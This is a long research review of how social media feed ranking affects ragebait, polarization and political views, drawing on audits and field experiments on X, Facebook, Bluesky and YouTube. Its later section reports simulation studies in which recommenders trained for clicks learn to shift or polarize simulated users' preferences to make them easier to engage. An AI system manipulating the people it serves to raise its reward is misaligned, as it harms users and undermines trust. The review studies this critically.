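Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support when he responded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier added that X had since given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post is by a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (This is probably the bonus for mutual follows that JOPR found in the August code.) The size of the improvement is Bier's own estimate, but a former executive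 had little reason to concede the cause if it were false. If the fix worked as he described, X greatly reduced one of the clearest faults in a large feed by changing how it weighted predicted replies.

A mismatch of values may not mean that people are getting posts they don't want. Someone who puts caring first and security last may still want to know about a burglary on their street. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because its participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to express. The order of posts in those value-ranked feeds was uncorrelated with the order in the participants' engagement-ranked feeds. This suggests that engagement ranking neither favors nor disfavors the values people ask for.

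*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that, for 51 far-left participants, Twitter (now X) amplified posts by far-left accounts they followed by about 22 per cent, with a margin of error from 5 to 43 per cent. A feed could fail to match users' values without filling up with their opponents' posts, for example by picking out the angriest posts from their allies.

### Changing the feed

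Audits compare lists of posts, but they can't show how people behave when they use a different feed over time. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. *Nature* published the study in May 2026, and Northwestern's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes it.

The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating X and Meta. The second was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", ranked very frequent posters lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

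Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. Its users also came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxicity and outrage. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

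This is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit in one respect, because users judged weeks of actual use instead of twenty posts in a survey. However, Bluesky leans left, and an academic team's ranking may differ a good deal from one a company has tuned for years. The engagement-ranked feed amplified contentious posts, which is supposed to increase engagement, but it did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what a commercial platform would give up by switching to the calmer feed.

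An earlier experiment suggests that the loss could be noticeable. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a fourth economist had 742 users of Facebook, X (then Twitter) and YouTube install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. It used software that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and hid anything that scored 0.2 or more. A score of 0.2 means that an estimated two in ten people would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Because this threshold is low, the extension must have hidden many posts that most readers would not have objected to.

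On Facebook, people with the cleaner feed spent about 9 per cent less time a day and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements, as one of the economists reported in ProMarket. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. Users moved some of their time to other sites such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

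Users could no longer react to the hidden posts, which a ranking might have treated as a loss of interest, but the platforms kept offering these users as much toxic material as they offered everyone else. Six weeks without those reactions apparently wasn't enough to change the systems' predictions.

A company that hides toxic posts therefore risks losing viewing time to its rivals, at least if it hides as many as this extension did. Gentler changes may reduce viewing time less. Milli and colleagues cite a study by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce liking or sharing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people can like and share as much as before while spending less time on the feed.

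### Should anyone believe the survey?

The people who spent less time on Facebook may have been worse off. Economists have generally trusted revealed preferences over stated ones, because what people say often fails to predict what they do, and people in a study may give the answers they think the researchers want. Users' behavior favors the ranked feeds, including in Twitter's internal tests. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement in a seven-week experiment.

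People can also value things they won't endorse. This objection weakens the Twitter audit less than it might seem to, because if people gave idealized answers about everything, they would rate both sets of posts lower and the difference between the sets would not change. Idealized answers could explain the result for politics only if they lowered the ratings more for the posts that the ranking favors. That might have happened, since those posts are angrier and few people like to admit that they enjoy a fight. But users mainly rejected attacks on their own side, which suggests that they answered candidly. If they had been trying to look good, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

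Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid idealized answers by having people build feeds themselves. They began with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react by instinct. They then saw eight more posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with a low-quality news source but gave that type one coin or none.

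Of the 38 eligible people, 34 showed a gap, but a gap was easy to show on this test. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gave one coin to a type of post was asking for nearly an average share of it. That person could show a gap by reacting to one low-quality post in eight, which is almost exactly what they had asked for.

Twenty of the 34 went on to the main task. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts for that user. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and were less similar to a ranking of the same posts by total engagement than random shuffles were. Participants mostly found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking, which one called a "war zone".

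The task shows that people can turn a general wish for accuracy or balance into an actual order of posts, which a yes-or-no survey can't show. But it is weak evidence about what they want for themselves. The researchers used imaginary users so that nobody would feel judged on their own tastes, but that changed the question to what somebody else ought to see. One participant left out a dark story because the imaginary reader didn't "need to deal with something like this". Nobody had to use the feeds afterwards, so we don't know whether they would have held anyone's attention. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, whereas a real feed would have been personalized.

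Kim and colleagues found that the curated feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, and they suggest that ranking by stated preference needn't create echo chambers. But their participants were choosing for other people, while users in the Twitter audit chose for themselves and dropped their opponents' posts. The studies differ in other ways too. Kim and colleagues, for example, deliberately balanced their set of posts. Still, a defender of revealed preferences would expect people to choose a politically mixed feed for others but not for themselves.

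Four of the twenty participants built something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, approaching the task as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up favoring eye-catching posts. Their stated preferences may have been sincere, but they lacked the knowledge to act on them, so their ratings of individual posts would have misled a platform about what they wanted.

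A better measure than clicks or ratings would make people back their opinions with something they care about. The economists who hid toxic posts tried this in a second experiment with 4,120 people. They varied how toxic a set of posts was, recorded whether people clicked through to the comments, and asked how much money they would want to read similar posts in a later task. People shown a more toxic set were 18 per cent more likely to click. The effect on the payment they asked for was mixed, and only some of the toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. A ranker that maximized clicks would promote those posts along with the toxic posts people didn't mind, because clicks don't distinguish between them.

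## Do feeds polarize people or shift their politics?

The tweets Twitter's algorithm picked left users feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, but Milli and colleagues measured only immediate reactions. To look for lasting effects, researchers have changed people's feeds for ten days to six months and then asked about their views.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. A feed could shift people's politics without changing this gap, for example by making everyone slightly more supportive of cutting immigration.

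### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics and its own researchers alter the feeds of consenting American users around the 2020 presidential election. The changes ran from 24 September to 23 December. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The first papers came out in July 2023.

The simplest experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one on both platforms. The team hypothesized that this would reduce polarization over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content. But *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in polarization over issues, affective polarization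 or political knowledge.

In another experiment, reported in IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), some Facebook users got feeds without reshared posts. They saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about the news afterward, but their opinions did not detectably change.

A third change targeted echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. The share from sources with the opposite leaning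 rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. For affective polarization, the sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD. The treatment group also engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than the control group did, which partly offset the reduction.

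One likely reason for the null result is that Facebook shows people little politics. For the median American user in 2020, 6.9 per cent of posts were political. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day. At that rate, about 18 would be political, roughly ten of them from like-minded sources. Removing a third of those ten would take away three or four posts a day from people who also hear about politics from television and friends. The number of uncivil posts people saw fell by only about 1.2 a day.

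Nyhan and colleagues give other reasons for caution. On ethical grounds, they only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. A three-month experiment also can't measure the effects of years of earlier use, although newer Facebook users responded no differently from long-time users.

*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary published with the papers, took them to show the limits of changing feeds as a remedy for polarization. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* similarly concluded that chronological feeds may not improve social media. Neither conclusion implies that ranking is harmless. Changing a feed can fail to help because the ranking did no damage, but also because the damage persists after the ranking is removed or because the replacement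 feed has its own faults.

### The emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures. Many people were posting false claims of voter fraud, and the changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these measures altered the control group's feed in the chronological experiment, and that the paper on that experiment had not reported them.

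Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This may not mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day, probably because of the emergency changes.

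A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. Undoing a 24 per cent drop gives 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, so the ranked feed's share would still have been about 22 per cent lower. This probably overcorrects, since the drop covers only about the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

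Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat also applies to the null result on attitudes, since the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made safer than usual. The usual ranked feed might have done more harm. The criticism matters less for the echo-chamber experiment, because both of its groups were on Facebook's ranked feed.

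Bagchi and colleagues object more broadly to who controls such experiments. Although the academics registered their plans in advance, platforms don't register changes to their rankings, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. A company that knew researchers were studying its feed could improve it only for the duration of the study.

### Turning X's ranking on

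Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For You" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited 4,965 American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off, whereas the Meta experiment had tested only turning it off.

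Turning the ranking on made people 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of opinions about policy and current news, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the ranking off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. The reported figures imply a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for that change, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 SD shift. Affective polarization did not change in either case.

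The percentages for particular questions show the pattern more clearly.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
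| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After seven weeks, people new to the ranked feed held much the same views as people who had used it all along. People who had just left it still held those views.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts that people follow. X's ranked feed showed users about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and about 3 per cent more liberal ones. It also showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organizations. People new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who follows an activist they found through the ranked feed will keep seeing that activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed, because switching doesn't change which accounts they follow.

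The researchers tested this by checking what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who were switched to the ranked feed for the experiment had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who were not switched. Turning the ranking off had no such effect.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for fewer than 300 people in each of the two groups that started on the chronological feed, so the difference of 3.7 percentage points in the table's last row amounts to about ten people. People who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it, since X's default is the ranked feed. They were older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. The difference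 between turning the ranking on and turning it off remained after adjusting for these traits, but an unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, might explain some of it.

The same mechanism may explain why people who quit Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less polarized, while those who kept using it without ranking in 2020 did not. People who quit stopped seeing the accounts altogether, but they also lost everything else about Facebook, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from ranking.

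It is less clear why the shift was to the right. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promotes highly engaging political posts, which were more conservative at that time. If so, the shift was a side effect of maximizing engagement, and the same objective could push people left in another country. An earlier study found a tilt towards right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that the results may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

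The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the two sides ended up further apart on policy even though their feelings about each other stayed the same.

### Moving the hostile posts

Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking and moved only certain posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent political posts to a language model, which picked out those hostile to the other party or to democracy, such as posts supporting political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds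 and up others'. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction.

People who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a feeling thermometer, and people who saw more became colder. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the researchers compared the effect to about three years of change in the United States, and that Democrats and Republicans responded alike. People with the calmer feed also spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes, perhaps only because they saw fewer posts.

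In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of changes for much longer. They chose three new rankers through a competition and added two of their own, then tested all five on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the same election. One ranker moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same but also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes, for example by showing liberals taking a typically conservative position. A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

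Taken together, the rankers lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the narrowing would undo about two and a half years of that rise. Some of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

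Only two of the rankers individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization. The one that added news reduced it by 0.044 SD, and the one that ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower reduced it by 0.042 SD. The news ranker did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. Together, the five rankers did not change well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, although trust in other people rose slightly.

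Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary of the project, reports that the team doesn't know why. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the news and stereotype rankers. News may be depressing, or these rankers may have pushed out posts that people valued. The title's claim about engagement is therefore true of X but not of Facebook or Reddit, and a feed can make people less polarized while making their time online slightly worse.

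Effects this small are hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

n = 16 / d²

people in each. An effect of 0.1 SD requires 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 SD requires nearly 18,000. Asking the same questions before the experiment reduces the number, because researchers can allow for where each person started. If earlier answers have a correlation of 0.8 with later ones, they need only 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, as many people, which is about 6,400 per group for an effect of 0.03 SD.

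The Ranking Challenge measured effects near the limit of what it could detect. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. But they tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time if the rankers had no effect. All five rankers' estimates for polarization were in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but the estimates are not independent because the rankers share a control group. Stronger support comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who found a similar effect using a similar method.

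Sample size also limits what the Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues can show about hostility. A referee of their plan, in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026), warned that the proposed 1,600 participants could reveal effects as small as 0.10 SD, but that feeds typically have much smaller effects on attitudes. The final sample was only a quarter larger. The experiment showed more clearly that the engagement-ranked feed made people's networks seem more hostile, but this doesn't mean that the users became more hostile themselves.

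Accounts of that experiment disagree about how users misjudged other people's tolerance of toxic posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports the opposite, that users thought their networks were less tolerant than they were. Kellogg's version is more likely to be right, because both accounts describe the result as a surprise, and it would not be surprising if seeing more toxic posts made such posts seem more acceptable. Kellogg's version also fits Brady's suggested explanation that toxic posts attract objections, which users also see.

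### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is what they changed. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted hostile political posts. Cutting like-minded sources on Facebook changed a large part of the feed but removed only slightly more than one uncivil post a day. A chronological feed neither selects for hostility nor removes it, and on Facebook it showed more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed did.

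Political posts also make up a larger share of what users see on X than on Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with 6.9 per cent for the median Facebook user. The teams classified posts differently and studied different groups of people, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. A change to how political posts are ranked therefore affects far more of what users see on X than on Facebook.

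Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The ten-day experiment found a bigger change in warmth than the six-month one, perhaps because people react most strongly to a new feed at first. Conversations and advertisements designed to reduce polarization lower it by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to Stray and colleagues, but most happen only once, and their effects may not last. A ranking keeps affecting users for as long as the platform uses it. Users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change, so the six-month result is probably closer than the ten-day result to the effect of a permanent change.

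Some attitudes are also harder to change than others. People's feelings about the parties are long-standing and tied to their identities, whereas most people had no settled view of the Trump investigations or Zelensky a few years before Gauthier and colleagues asked about them. That may be why X's ranking changed opinions about the news but not feelings about the other side.

It also matters what each new feed was compared with. The experiments by Piccardi and by Stray and their colleagues show that ranking can change how much people dislike the other side, but they don't show that engagement ranking increased that dislike. The best evidence on that comes from comparisons with chronological feeds, and neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization. Someone who cites feeds as an example of harmful optimization can fairly say that platforms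 could have built a better feed but didn't, though there is much less support for the claim that ranking has made people hate each other.

### What changes for everybody

All of these experiments gave a new feed to some people and compared them with others on the same platform. Suppose a new ranking changes polarization by a among the people who use it. Suppose it also changes what those people write and share, which affects everyone by b once the whole platform has adopted it, and in proportion before then. If a share m of users have the new ranking, then

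change among people with it = a + bm

change among people without it = bm

difference between them = a

The experiment measures a, but launching the new ranking for everyone would change polarization by a + b. If a is −0.03 SD and b is −0.05, the launch would reduce polarization by 0.08 SD, nearly three times the reduction measured in the experiment. If b is +0.05, the launch would increase polarization by 0.02 SD, even though the experiment showed a decrease. Adding participants doesn't help measure b, because the difference between the groups is still a even when half the platform has the new ranking.

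Stray and colleagues expect that changing one person's feed will affect that person's friends (b) in the same direction as it affects that person (a). They cite evidence that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts, so making one person's feed less polarizing should also make their friends' feeds less polarizing. They also expect their result to understate a, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

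Creators may matter more than friends. If a platform rewarded constructive posts, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write them, just as American politicians learned that incivility got more attention. But they would be writing for a classifier, and some would probably find ways to sound compassionate while attacking their opponents. The Ranking Challenge gave creators almost no reason to change their posts in either way, because fewer than 10,000 people had the new feeds.

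Content on a platform also reaches people who never use it. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, noted that only about 21 per cent of American adults say they use X, but that journalists and politicians bring what they find there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. If X's ranking changes which stories reporters think are important, an experiment will not detect that effect, because both groups in the experiment read the same newspapers. A/B tests miss harm to society for the same reason.

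These effects could be large or negligible, and experiments on individuals can't measure them. Researchers could learn more by changing the ranking for whole communities, such as randomly chosen towns, so that friends and local politicians would all use the same kind of feed. They would need a platform's cooperation and a great many towns, and they would still miss any effect on national politicians, who write the same posts for every town.

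## Do recommenders change what people want in order to predict them better?

X's ranked feed made some users' opinions more conservative, so feeds can influence what people think. Newspapers, friends and advertisements do that too. In *Human Compatible*, Russell makes the much stronger claim that feeds have learned to make people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict.

An intermediate claim is that training rewards a recommender for changing its users. A feed might change people's tastes by accident, as a supermarket does through what it stocks, so evidence that feeds influence people doesn't establish this incentive. Training might also reward a change that no real system has found a way to cause, so evidence of the incentive doesn't establish that what Russell describes has happened.

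People often conflate these claims. CITRIS announced that a Berkeley-led study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". But the study used simulated users, and according to the study, the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

### How a simulated recommender learned to polarize

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users' preferences if that earned it more clicks, which they call user tampering. Their recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One of the five simulated users, labelled "strong left", clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others.

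Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. They based this on research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They did not give the recommender this information. Like Facebook's notification system, it used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action.

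With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and after that it mostly showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't shift the centrist's tastes, so it showed posts that matched them.

A small calculation shows how this gets more clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post by 5 percentage points (an invented figure). A myopic ranker always shows left-wing posts, because the user has a 40 per cent chance of clicking on them and only a 10 per cent chance of clicking on right-wing ones. Over 30 posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. A long-horizon ranker can show seven right-wing posts first. These bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but they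 raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75 per cent. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95.

More generally, if the ranker opens with k opposing posts out of N, and k is no more than seven, its gain over the myopic ranker is

k × [0.05 × (N − k) − 0.3]

Each opposing post loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.05 clicks for every left-wing post that follows, so the strategy increases total clicks only if more than six left-wing posts follow. If an opposing post raised the chance of a click by 1 percentage point instead of 5, the strategy would never increase total clicks within 30 posts.

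The incentive therefore depends on how easily people change and how far ahead training counts rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose values that made tampering worthwhile. Even then, it earned only about as much as picking sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticking with whichever had done best. They found it worrying that Q-learning kept settling on the polarizing strategy anyway. But the result also suggests that tampering had only a small advantage, which training on noisy data from real people might not find.

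### Engagement from people who have changed

The Berkeley study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated something closer to Russell's mechanism. Each simulated user's tastes were a point on a circle. Users preferred items close to their tastes but gradually adopted tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there.

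They scored each recommender by the engagement it got. They also scored the same choices by the tastes users started with, and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

| Ranker | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
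| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon ranker got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one, but from items that users would not have valued at all under their initial preferences. On a platform that recorded only engagement, it would appear to be the better system.

The ranker in the last row was also rewarded for satisfying the two other sets of tastes, which kept it from moving people as far. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower, at 5.28 rather than 7.49. Carroll and colleagues describe this as slightly lower, but companies launch new systems to gain half a per cent. The penalty can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A recommender tied to an old model of the user's tastes would serve them badly.

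The myopic ranker moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less. Other simulations produce extremism without any planning. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes a model by Rossi and colleagues in which a simple recommender chooses between two articles at opposite extremes. When the user clicks on one, their opinion moves towards it and the recommender shows them more like it. The more extreme the user becomes, the more they click. In Davidson and Ye's own simulation, populations that started neutral were the most likely to polarize, while those already polarized did not become more so. So even proof that a feed had made people more extreme would not show that training had rewarded the change.

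### Is a myopic ranker safe?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that keeping rankers myopic can fail as a remedy, even if long horizons create the incentive to change users. They call an incentive "hidden" when changing the users would improve a system's performance but its training doesn't lead it to do so. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

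Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. An agent that considers only its immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large groups now often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores when the method compared them, so it was more likely to copy them.

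The same method had a similar effect on a toy news recommender. In this simulation, seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who get articles they don't care for visit less often. Copying the best recommenders made predictions improve faster, but it also made the users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. The audience usually ended up with a single type of user, which makes it easier to predict even if no one's interests change.

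Even if each ranker is myopic, a company's A/B tests work a little like the copying step, because the company keeps the version whose users engaged more. A version that happened to shift its users' tastes in a way that raised engagement before the test ended would be more likely to be kept. Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests, so this is only a possibility. They tried to stop each system from benefiting from changes it had caused by repeatedly moving it to a different set of users. That worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

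Few real feeds plan as far ahead as the simulated ones, but some already use reinforcement learning, as Kuaishou does in its retention system. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) goes too far when it describes reinforcement learning for recommendations as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed.

### What YouTube shows to partisans

Most field research on whether recommenders make people extreme is about YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that its recommendations led viewers from moderate videos to increasingly extreme ones. YouTube changed its system in 2019 and said this had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) also found a decline in conspiracy recommendations, although YouTube was still likely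 to follow one conspiracy video with another.

In the largest audit, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues had 100,000 software-run accounts each watch 100 videos of a particular political slant (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, 2023). They then recorded each account's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. They scored each video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter.

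YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched an account's politics. For the most right-wing accounts, the first video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time. But the recommendations hardly became more extreme as the accounts followed them. The average slant of the matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing ones.

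Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had labelled conspiratorial, alt-right or otherwise problematic. These never exceeded 2.5 per cent of recommendations, yet more than 32 per cent of accounts got at least one. The two figures are compatible. If 2 per cent of recommendations come from such channels, an account that follows 20 recommendations has a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of getting at least one.

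Studies of real people's browsing histories suggest that the recommender plays a smaller part. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) summarizes these studies as finding that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos as the months passed or as a session went on, and that their viewing closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. In one study, by Chen, Nyhan and others, people who watched extremist channels tended to subscribe to them.

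### Why audits and browsing histories disagree

Audit accounts usually click on whatever YouTube recommends, while people choose what to watch. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) shows in simulation that this difference could explain the conflicting results. The simulated recommender suggests items that similar users have consumed. The items cover five political topics, and the most extreme topics appeal to the fewest people.

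When simulated users picked recommendations at random, as an audit account might, extreme items became more common. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they consumed no more extreme items than they would have without a recommender. Most users passed over the extreme items, so the recommender suggested them less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry, because the effect depends on how few people like a topic.

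The model is meant as a possible explanation rather than a realistic picture of YouTube, and it was run with only one set of parameters. It can explain why a recommender doesn't flood people with extreme videos, but because its users' tastes never change, it can't show whether watching those videos changes anyone.

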